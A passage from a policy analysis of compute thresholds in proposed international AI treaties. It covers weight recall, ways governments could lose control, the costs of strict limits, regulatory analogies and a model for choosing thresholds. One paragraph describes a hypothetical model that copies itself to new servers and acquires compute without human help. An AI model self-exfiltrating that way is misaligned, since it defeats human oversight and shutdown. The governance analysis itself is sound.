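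If China asked the United States to have a company delete a dangerous model, and the company deleted every copy, the United States would still struggle to prove it. Even complete, tamper-proof logs of the training run would not be enough, because someone might have extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers secret data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer has the best opportunity to do this. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would make proof harder still, because it lets the technical body collect its own copies.

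Anyone who kept a copy of the model would need little hardware to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but according to Barnett a few are enough to run it. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored has the computing capacity of sixteen H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of one of today's top open models. A model trained below the threshold might be smaller, and Puri's results suggest that the model size needed for a given level of performance is shrinking.

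Recalling a model gets harder the more widely its weights have spread. If one company has guarded the model closely, a government can at least put that company under surveillance. If the company has shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly be certain of it. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, Barnett thinks stopping them from running the model could become effectively impossible.

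He also considers a future model that could copy itself to new servers and obtain computing power without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. Even those might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

### After the deadlock

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is:

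| Rating | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Failure to track existing chips; failure to track new chips; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
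| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some depend on degree. For example, he thinks governments with enough political support could recover chips from hidden facilities, but that the spread of chips to very many owners might be permanent.

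A deadlock over a threshold is not on the list. It most resembles a state refusing verification, a political failure that a new government or a change of mind could end. However, Barnett also marks which problems can cause others, and he thinks a refusal could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. A reversible political failure can therefore have an almost irreversible result, which is the best reason to care whether the threshold tightens or loosens while the governments argue.

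If the governments end the deadlock after somebody has trained such a model, a lower threshold would stop others from training models like it but would do nothing about existing copies. The governments would also have to control inference, which means running models that already exist. At a minimum, Barnett says, they would have to monitor the developer's inference and guard the weights against theft. Even that would fail if someone had already taken a copy. To go further, governments would also have to supervise small clusters and check that their chips ran only approved models.

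Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to avoid such intrusive controls by stopping dangerous training first. They already accept that recall is limited for models that predate the treaty, which people may go on using.

Researchers who had learned to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would also still know how after the parties lowered the threshold to 10^23, and any further algorithmic improvements would build on that knowledge.

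A late agreement would still be worth having if the dangerous model could only speed up research, because its users would need computing power to train a successor, and limits on training could delay them. But if the model could cause a catastrophe by itself, a new training threshold would offer almost no protection against existing copies.

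## The costs of a threshold that is too strict

If the threshold fell during a deadlock, training a dangerous model would become harder, but the limit would also affect more and more people who had no intention of training one. Small developers and academic researchers would need permission for ordinary work or have to give it up, and society would lose some of the systems they would have built. Inspectors would have more runs to examine and more places to search. People who thought the limit senseless might stop obeying it.

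Each of these costs tends to make the next one worse. A university group that waits months for approval may abandon its project, so nobody gets the benefits, or it may go ahead in secret, which gives inspectors another hidden run to look for. The more time inspectors spend on harmless runs, the longer honest applicants wait and the more likely cheats are to escape detection. Once applicants see cheats going undetected, they have less reason to apply.

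A compute threshold can become too strict even if it stays fixed, because computation gets cheaper and more actors cross the threshold every year. Lowering the threshold speeds this up.

### Small developers and lost benefits

MIRI expects a run of 10^24 FLOP to cost around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, would cost about $10,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $20,000 on declaring a run, opening its code and data to inspectors and waiting for their answer. That would add 2% to the cost of the larger run and triple the cost of the smaller one. A large company can employ people to deal with inspectors, but a doctoral student usually can't.

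A falling prohibition threshold would eventually forbid even work done on a modest budget. After two years of falling by a factor of three each year, it would ban runs that need only about $25,000 worth of chips, which many university departments could afford.

MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". The loss would be limited at first, because people could keep using models that predate the treaty. But developers rely on post-training to adapt those models to new purposes. Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which would drop to 10^22 in just over two years if it also fell 3x a year. A hospital could then probably still make modest adjustments to an old model, but might not be able to retrain it extensively on medical records.

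The research ban makes a falling threshold harsher for honest developers, because the whitelist keeps new algorithms out of monitored runs. A threshold that fell 3x a year to offset algorithmic progress would cut developers' compute without letting them use the algorithms that justified the cut. After two years, the best new model they could lawfully train would use the old methods and a ninth of the compute. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that is a loss of about 0.37 units, or two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Somebody who used illicit algorithms in an unmonitored run would still get the full benefit of those algorithms. When the parties wrote the schedule, they would also have to guess how well the research ban would work.

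### How many models a fixed threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have used more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and how many more than 10^26.

They start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1x a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4x, from a detailed forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3x, the past growth in training compute. They give the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. They then assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

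To divide that compute among models of different sizes, they assume that the pattern of 2017 to 2023 continues, when each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much compute in total. They also have to guess how much of each year's training compute goes into the largest run, so they draw that share from a distribution centred between 5% and 50%. Running the calculation a thousand times gives these cumulative totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

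| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast was reasonably accurate at first. Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, against a median forecast of 23. By April 2025 the count had reached about 30, with 2 models above 10^26. Those counts are compatible with the forecast of 45 and 7 by the end of the year, but they cover only the first few months of a four-year forecast. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023 and found every actual count inside the 90% interval, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which makes the check weaker evidence than it looks.

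The number of models has also grown quickly at lower compute levels. Their data include 3 models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2021 and 19 by the end of 2023. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 in mid-2025, though perhaps by different criteria.

The forecast may be too low because its underlying database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or cost more than a million dollars to train, and misses many smaller ones. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify an existing model, which may acquire legal duties too. On the other hand, it includes models released only in China, which neither the EU nor the United States would regulate.

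A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP would prevent most of these models, but the forecast still helps measure how quickly coverage can grow under a fixed threshold. In the median forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises sevenfold in four years, with more models crossing the line each year than the year before. The treaty's monitoring threshold is a thousand times lower, where the data are poor and far more people can afford to train models.

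Kumar and Manning found one kind of threshold that would cover a steady number of new models. If it included only models within a factor of ten of the largest existing run, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models each year. But such a threshold rises as the largest runs grow, and a ban on large runs is meant to prevent that growth.

If a treaty's inspectors had more applications than they could handle, the backlog would stop lawful work under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which requires written approval. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, silence normally counts as approval after thirty days, so unexamined runs could go ahead.

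### What sixteen chips can do

Lowering the threshold also makes violations harder to find. MIRI notes that a developer using 100,000 chips for a 10^26 FLOP run is much more noticeable than one using 1,000 chips for a 10^24 FLOP run. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored would fill two standard servers, and MIRI concedes that a cluster this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

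MIRI takes some comfort from the two years that such a cluster would need to perform 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that length would be unprecedented and somebody might detect it. The comfort disappears as the threshold falls:

| Prohibition threshold | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it | Years until the threshold falls this far at 3x a year | At 6x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
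| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 17.5 hours | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

If the threshold were 10^22 FLOP, someone could complete a banned run in a week on two servers in a back room. Better chips would make the cluster smaller and cheaper, but they would not shorten the run, because the limit on unmonitored clusters applies to their total capacity.

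The prohibition threshold would also have met the monitoring threshold by then, so no lawful run would be large enough to need approval. Inspectors would lose their main source of evidence about what new models can do. If the monitoring threshold fell at the same pace to preserve the gap, it would be 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that in under two hours, and a single H100 in a little over a day. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and other ordinary users would not exceed it by mistake.

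The parties could instead lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. With a limit of four H100s, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a month. But inspectors would then have to register and watch every cluster larger than half a standard server, and they already struggle to find clusters of sixteen H100s.

### Older limits that became stricter by standing still

American export controls on high-performance computers had this problem in the 1990s. The government rated computers by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a machine rated above 2,000 to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines soon passed that figure. In 1999, Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine the US government classed as a weapon. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit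 several times, reaching 190,000 by early 2002, 95 times the 1996 figure.

A 1997 law added unnecessary delay by requiring the president to notify Congress and then wait 180 days before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice of a sale. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

Export controls are only partly comparable to a treaty. They are meant to deny a rival some advantage, which has little point when the technology is on sale everywhere. A dangerous training run, however, does not become safe because more people can afford it. The history of export controls is therefore a better argument for raising a monitoring threshold than for raising a prohibition threshold. The United States could also change its own limit without asking China or Russia.

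The US limit on unreported cash transactions has changed much less. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks and other financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and had not adjusted it for inflation when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the system. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the growth in filings since fiscal year 2002 at about 62%, and inflation may have contributed to that growth. An inflation-adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that adjusting the limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

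Institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024, about 56,000 a day, according to FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects them. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used only a small portion.

Cash reports have some use. The US tax authority gives an average of 866,178 searches a year against them (IRS, 2026). Among investigations that began with a report from this system, about 9% began with a cash report and 89% with a suspicious activity report, which a bank files when a transaction looks wrong, even though institutions file more than four times as many cash reports. According to FinCEN figures in the ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication, the FBI linked between 16% and 40% of its investigations to one of the two kinds of report, depending on the crime.

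Inflation reduced the real value of the cash limit by a factor of about 7 in half a century. If compute per dollar improves 1.5x a year, the hardware cost of crossing a frozen compute threshold would fall by the same factor in about five years. The cash limit also became stricter without a deadlock. The Treasury had set it by regulation and could change it without a foreign government's consent.

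A compute threshold differs from the cash limit in important ways, however. A customer can make a deposit whether or not anybody ever reads the report, whereas a developer under the agreement by Scher and colleagues has to wait for an inspector. A neglected compute threshold could therefore disrupt ordinary work more than a neglected cash limit does. Missing a dangerous training run could also be far worse than missing a suspicious deposit, so it may be worth examining a great many harmless runs to find a dangerous one. Finally, inflation was a reason to raise the cash limit, with no opposing reason to lower it, but a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

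### A new limit on rented chips

A recent rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, may soon drift in the same direction. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives these companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance depends on its peak speed and the length of the numbers it works with, and exporters add up the figures for all the chips involved. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison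 Foerster, explains that they must also count data centres that work as a linked whole as one.

According to National Law Review (2026), it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to exceed the limit, but only 334 of the newer B200s or 223 of the B300s. If the limit stays fixed while chips improve, smaller and smaller installations will need a licence.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. That forecast is for a rule only weeks old, whose limit is about 47 times the capacity of the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. A treaty that covered smaller clusters and applied to everybody would produce far more work. The present caseload may already strain BIS, which ChinaTalk describes as remarkably slow, with licence processing times that have risen steeply in recent years.

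Unlike a treaty's compute threshold, the rule also limits the capacity of the chips a company can use but not how long it can use them. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 758 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days and 10^25 in about five months. A company just under the limit could therefore train a model well above the treaty's prohibition threshold without anyone needing a licence.

### Why people might stop complying

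If a threshold fell low enough for ordinary users to cross it by accident, inspectors would have to decide whether to punish them. Punishing harmless mistakes would make the treaty look unreasonable, but ignoring them would give deliberate violators an excuse.

Long training runs present a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses sixteen H100s for a lawful two-year run of just under 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold then falls 3x a year. The run would exceed the new threshold after about ten months, when it was less than half finished. The parties could exempt runs already under way, but a developer could then start a run early just to keep the old limit.

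Affected companies are already unhappy about the rules on cash and rented chips. The American Bankers Association (ABA 2024) complained to FinCEN that cash reports are "no longer inherently tied to combating financial crime" and take up a growing share of banks' compliance resources. The ABA is a lobby group with an obvious interest in less paperwork, and its inflation-adjusted limit of nearly $170,000 is more than twice GAO's because it adjusts for inflation from an earlier date. But GAO's findings support the basic complaint.

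BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of the deals under which data centres rented chips to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past conduct "significant but contestable". A treaty with a published schedule would at least spare developers such surprises.

None of this proves that people break a rule more often as it gets stricter. Banks still file enormous numbers of cash reports despite their objections. But banks are large, registered institutions that regulators can easily find, whereas a treaty with a very low threshold would depend on people with two servers cooperating. If those people believed that others were ignoring the ban, they would expect to give up the benefits of a better model by complying and gain little safety in return.

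A government might also lose patience if its universities and start-ups wanted relief and the other side vetoed every increase. It could then stop enforcing the threshold at home or leave the treaty, even if the threshold had a sound technical basis.

### Lighter duties, exemptions and more inspectors

Governments could respond to wider coverage without raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments reduce the duties on less risky models while expanding their own capacity to regulate, or exempt some models from the rules. For instance, a developer could file a short declaration for a small run and deal with inspectors only for a larger one.

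The cash-reporting system offers some support for this. Filing a form takes little effort, and the system has lasted for decades with a limit that covers millions of routine transactions. If a treaty's monitoring threshold required only a declaration, it could probably cover a great many runs before the monitoring system broke down.

Exemptions have a less encouraging record. GAO's *Money Laundering* reported that institutions had filed nearly 50 million cash reports by April 1993, and that the volume was making analysis difficult, expensive and slow. GAO noted that banks could have exempted many of the routine transactions, and it supported a bill to encourage this. Banks filed over 15 million reports in 2006 alone, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) still recommended greater use of exemptions. In 2024, GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

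Somebody also has to check that an exempted use is genuine. The rented-chip rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ChinaTalk points out that the operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much computing power could fall outside the rule. MIRI's agreement could lead to similar exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and inspectors would have to check that a supposed medical model was not general-purpose.

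More inspectors would shorten the queue for approval, but they would do much less about a hidden cluster of sixteen chips, because the hard part is knowing where to look. A prohibition threshold also cannot rely on lighter duties, since a developer above it cannot lawfully proceed without an exemption.

The same deadlock could also block any of these remedies. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, either government could block a new exemption just as it could block a new threshold, and a government that wanted tighter limits might refuse exemptions that weakened them. The parties would do better to agree on the exemptions, and on how to pay for more inspectors, before they let the threshold start to fall.

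## Weighing the two errors under uncertainty

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, as MIRI warns. If governments knew, they could set the threshold just below that amount and avoid most of the harm from making it too loose or too strict. Since they don't, any threshold the parties choose will probably be wrong in one direction or the other, and they have to decide how much of each risk to accept.

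### A rule for choosing the threshold

Let *D* be the base-10 logarithm of the training compute at which a model becomes dangerous, so that *D* = 25 means danger begins at 10^25 FLOP. Let *x* be the logarithm of the threshold. If *x* is above *D*, the threshold is too loose, and each order of magnitude of looseness costs *a*. If *x* is below *D*, the threshold is too strict, and each order of magnitude of strictness costs *b*. The expected loss is

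L(x) = a × E[max(x − D, 0)] + b × E[max(D − x, 0)]

where E stands for the average over everything that *D* might be. Let *p* be the probability that *D* lies below *x*. Raising *x* by a small step adds to the loss at rate *a* if the threshold is already too loose, and reduces it at rate *b* if it is still too strict. The slope of L is therefore *a* × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

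p = b / (a + b)

If the two errors are equally harmful, *p* is one half and the parties should set the threshold at the median estimate of *D*. If a threshold that is too loose does nine times as much harm as one that is too strict, they should accept only a 10% chance of being too loose.

Forecasters have used this rule for decades. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) credits it to papers from 1978 and 1997, and mentions electricity grid operators deciding how much capacity to hold in reserve. Grid operators can estimate the odds from years of records, but the parties to a treaty would have to rely on judgement.

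### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the parties believe *D* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 1, and that being too loose is nine times as bad as being too strict. The best threshold then has 10% of the distribution below it, which puts it 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at about 10^24.7 FLOP. Under the same beliefs about *D*, the draft treaties' threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be best only if being too loose were about 43 times as bad as being too strict.

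Suppose the parties deadlock for two years while the compute needed for any given capability falls 3x a year. The mean of *D* drops to about 25.05. The frozen threshold of 10^24.7 then has a 37% chance of being too loose, and the best threshold is about 10^23.8. The expected loss from the frozen threshold is about 65% higher than from the best one.

| Cost of looseness relative to strictness | Standard deviation of D | Best threshold at the start | Best threshold after two years | Chance that the frozen threshold is too loose after two years |
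|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.8 | 37% |
| Equal | 1 | 10^26.0 | 10^25.0 | 83% |
| 9 times | 2 | 10^23.4 | 10^22.5 | 21% |
| 9 times | 0.5 | 10^25.4 | 10^24.4 | 73% |

If the two errors are equally harmful, the parties set a much higher starting threshold and accept an even chance that it is too loose. Wider uncertainty lowers the best threshold when looseness is the more harmful error, because *D* is more likely to lie far below the mean. Wider uncertainty also makes two years of drift matter less, since a ninefold change is small compared with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction.

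The rate of progress is also uncertain, so the range for *D* widens as a deadlock goes on. Epoch AI estimates progress at 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If that estimate held under the treaty, the standard deviation of *D* would grow from 1 to about 1.5 in two years, and the best threshold would then be about 10^22.1. However, a cap on compute would probably slow progress.

The harm from an overly strict threshold depends on what the threshold requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a large system with the government often has no substantial downside, whereas rules that prevent deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis. If excess strictness did only 1/99 as much harm as excess looseness, the best threshold in the example would be 10^23.7 rather than 10^24.7. This difference in harm is a good reason to set a monitoring threshold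 below a prohibition threshold, though the treaty drafts that make developers wait for approval impose more than registration.

In every row of the table, the best threshold falls ninefold in two years. The same would be true for any *a* and *b*, and for any other loss function that depends only on the distance between the threshold and *D*. If every possible value of *D* moves down by the same amount, so does the best threshold. Two governments that disagree about the level could therefore still agree on how fast it should fall. This assumes that they have learned nothing else about *D* in the meantime and that strictness does no more harm at a low threshold than at a high one, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

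### The cliff in the fog

MIRI defends a low threshold by analogy with a driver in fog, who should brake hard if he knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. MIRI argues that ignorance about the dangerous level of compute is likewise a reason for caution. The fog corresponds to a wide distribution for *D*, and the cliff to very large harm from too loose a threshold.

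A real cliff doesn't fit the linear losses above, because going slightly over the edge is as bad as going far over. Suppose any threshold above *D* brings a fixed loss *K*, while each order of magnitude of strictness still adds a loss of *b*. The best threshold is then the point where the hazard rate equals *b* / *K*. The hazard rate is the chance, per order of magnitude, that *D* lies just above the threshold, given that it does not lie below. With the same beliefs about *D*, the best threshold is about 10^23.3 if *K* is 100 times *b*, and about 10^22.5 if *K* is 1,000 times *b*. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) reach a related result in *Acting in the Darkness*, which studies pollution with an unknown tipping point. Under mild conditions, they find that a higher hazard rate calls for more restraint early on.

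Penalties that grow faster than the error can favour a looser threshold. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), on staffing call centres, explains that squaring the errors on both sides changes the best forecast from a quantile to an expectile. In the example, squaring both errors and keeping the nine-to-one weights would raise the best threshold from 10^24.7 to about 10^25.1, because a threshold that is much too strict would also be penalised heavily.

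The parties' ignorance alone cannot settle the matter either. If setting the threshold too loose is nine times as bad as setting it too strict, and the standard deviation is 4 orders of magnitude, the best threshold is about 10^20.9 FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips could reach in about thirteen hours. The less the parties knew, the lower they would have to set the threshold, with no natural lower limit.

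The economics of irreversible choices also comes with qualifications. Guillouet and Martimort trace one argument for waiting to papers from 1974: when a decision cannot be undone and its consequences are uncertain, waiting keeps options open. Releasing a dangerous model that nobody can recall is such a decision. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, examine when economic theory justifies a precautionary principle on these grounds. In a book chapter on the same subject, they find only a weak economic basis for the intuition that more uncertainty calls for preserving more flexibility, because other effects can work against it. For instance, people facing an uncertain future may want to leave more wealth to it, which would count against giving up AI's economic benefits.

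The analogy is more useful for comparing defaults than for choosing a number. A car stays where it is once the driver has braked, but a frozen compute threshold becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, so a government that accepts MIRI's argument should want the threshold to fall during a deadlock. MIRI admits that even its starting values are a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP would still be too little with algorithms that somebody develops illegally afterwards.

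### Whether a deadlocked body has learned anything

Heim and Koessler draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty because they expect a threshold set low out of caution to rise as evidence accumulates.

In the example, the best threshold is the mean of *D* minus 1.28 standard deviations, with the subtracted amount serving as a margin for uncertainty. A regulator cannot know whether new evidence will raise or lower the mean, but can expect it to reduce the standard deviation. If two years of research halved the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, the best threshold would rise by a factor of about 4.4. Over the same period, algorithmic progress at 3x a year would lower it by a factor of 9. To justify leaving the threshold unchanged, the parties would have to cut the standard deviation to about a quarter of its original value. If algorithms improved only 1.5x a year, cutting it to about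 73% of that value would be enough.

The parties can learn in two ways, which Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call learning by doing and learning by waiting. A developer learns by doing when it scales a technology up and sees what happens, and by waiting when time alone brings new understanding. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It proves that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer knows privately. A threshold that rose automatically during a deadlock would lack the policy's essential feature, because it would rise regardless of what anyone had discovered. The proof also assumes a single regulator who can act on new evidence, which a deadlocked council cannot do.

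A prohibition threshold prevents most learning by doing above it. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes an exception that would let one secure international laboratory train models above the threshold and study how to control them. The laboratory could produce the evidence needed to raise the threshold, but it would also run the experiments that the ban exists to prevent.

Existing models also provide some evidence. MIRI believes today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, although they may be close to some dangerous capabilities. The largest known runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If the parties were certain that a run of that size was safe with the algorithms available when the treaty began, they could rule out every value of *D* below 26, and the best threshold in the example would rise from 10^24.7 to about 10^26.1.

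But harm can take time to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study disasters, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, that begin when some quantity passes an unknown level but become visible only later. They argue that assuming every level already reached is safe is a mistake, because a catastrophe may already be under way. The absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety after a fast recent rise, and becomes stronger only if the quantity then holds steady.

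Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance each year of causing harm that everyone can see. If developers reached 10^26 FLOP three months ago and no such harm has occurred, the best threshold rises only from 10^24.7 to 10^24.8 FLOP. It rises to about 10^25.0 after one year without such harm, and to about 10^25.9 after three.

The choice of default therefore affects how much the parties can learn. If they freeze the threshold, better algorithms keep raising the capability that lawful models can reach, so the newest ones never have a long record of safe use. If they lower it as fast as algorithms improve, the best lawful models stay at about the same level of capability, and each year of safe use strengthens the case for relaxing the limit later. Models that predate the treaty would accumulate a record either way, so this difference matters only once new lawful models surpass them.

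Waiting could also give safety research time to catch up, which would raise *D*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how much this depends on how productive that research is. In one scenario, the most advanced model is about 57 times too dangerous for a proposed limit on monthly risk. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all of a developer's compute. If development could take at most 30 months in total, the limit would be achievable only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The assumed productivity is based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that nobody has measured the true figure. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that regulators often cannot know beforehand whether learning is possible at all.

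The deadlock is weak evidence that the two governments have learned little that they agree on. If both had become convinced that the threshold was needlessly strict, both would gain from raising it. One might still hold out to win a concession or keep a rival back, so a failed vote doesn't prove that they have learned nothing. But it would be odd to let the threshold rise on the assumption that understanding had improved when the governments had just failed to agree that it had.

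### When a stricter line catches fewer dangerous runs

Contrary to the assumption so far, a lower threshold may not always be safer, because small runs are harder to find. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 70% of dangerous runs would exceed a certain threshold and that inspectors would detect 90% of those, catching 63% of all dangerous runs. A lower threshold might cover 95% of dangerous runs, but if inspectors detected only 60% of those, they would catch 57% of the total. They would need to detect about 66% to match the higher threshold.

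This comparison leaves out deterrence. Under the looser threshold, 30% of dangerous runs are legal and another 7% are illegal but escape detection. Under the stricter one, the figures are 5% and 38%. A ban can deter only the illegal runs, and some developers may give those up even if inspectors would probably have missed them. If the ban deterred about a fifth of the developers who would otherwise have escaped detection, the two thresholds would do equally well. Stronger deterrence would favour the stricter one.

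Economists have had a similar argument about safety and pollution standards. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised agencies with too few inspectors to choose a less strict standard than they would if everyone complied. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that this advice depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the violation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had assumed a fixed penalty, so a stricter standard made compliance more expensive without raising the penalty for violations. If the penalty grew with the size of the violation, lowering a compute threshold would also raise the penalty for a large illegal run. A treaty that lowered its threshold would therefore work better with penalties that increase with the amount of excess compute.

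If detection gets worse as the threshold falls, strictness does more harm at 10^22 FLOP than at 10^24. The best threshold would then fall by less than the factor of nine in the example, and further cuts below some level may make the world less safe. Finding that level would require estimates of how often inspectors detect runs of different sizes. MIRI chose to give ease of monitoring little weight.

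### Governments that weigh the errors differently

Two governments could agree about *D* and still want different thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the value judgements involved: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Gan avoids weighing the two kinds of loss against each other by reporting them separately. In the scenario above, doing safety research first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but a treaty council would have to decide on less obvious ones.

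National interest adds to the disagreement. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer may ignore some of the harm it does to others, or receive an unusually large share of the gains. The same could be true of a country with a strong AI industry, since a catastrophe could harm people everywhere while much of the profit stayed at home. Its government would then give less weight to the harm from a threshold that is too loose than the world as a whole should.

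A government that expects a disaster may also reject caution. Liski and Salanié find that when a disaster is probably on its way and little can be done to reduce the damage, the best policy is to enjoy the benefits while they last. If restraint can still limit the damage, the same belief is a reason for more caution. Two governments might both fear that a dangerous model already exists and vote in opposite directions, because only one thinks restraint would still help.

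Such differences can produce a deadlock. Suppose the threshold is 10^24.7 FLOP and two governments hold the beliefs about *D* from the example. The cautious one considers a threshold that is too loose nine times as bad as one that is too strict, while the more relaxed one considers the two errors equally bad. At the start, the cautious government is satisfied and the relaxed one would prefer 10^26. After two years in which algorithms improve 3x a year, the cautious government wants 10^23.8, but the relaxed one wants about 10^25.0, which is still above the existing threshold, so it vetoes any cut. It would begin to prefer a threshold below 10^24.7 after about two years and eight months, or after more than seven years if algorithms improved only 1.5x a year.

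Uncertainty about *D* may prevent agreement even between governments that weigh the errors in the same way. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, concludes that treaties can easily keep countries away from a known catastrophic threshold if the benefits of avoiding it are high enough. This holds even when countries are unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation typically collapses when they are unsure where the threshold lies.

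Laboratory experiments support this. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups of players who must pay to avoid a shared loss usually succeed when they know the threshold and almost always fail when they don't. Even when they don't know it, they cooperate more than players who face no threshold. A compute treaty differs from these games because its inspectors can stop a country from secretly contributing less than its share. But the parties must still agree on each new compute threshold without knowing where the danger begins.

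Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that players' behaviour changes sharply at a certain level of uncertainty, with cooperation succeeding below it and failing above it. If governments behave similarly, research that narrowed the range for *D* might help end a deadlock even if it left the average estimate unchanged.

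## Whether inference compute makes the direction matter less

The calculations so far assume that training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and showed that a developer could also get better results by using more computation each time the model ran. If capability came mostly from this inference compute, a training threshold would control very little, and it would hardly matter whether the threshold fell, stayed fixed or rose during a deadlock.

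### How a finished model gets better results

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a trained model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps and can try something else if it finds a mistake. Users can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and pick the best answer with a test or a vote. Or they can run one or more copies as agents that work through a long task with tools such as a web browser. These methods don't change the model's weights, so they don't add to its training compute.

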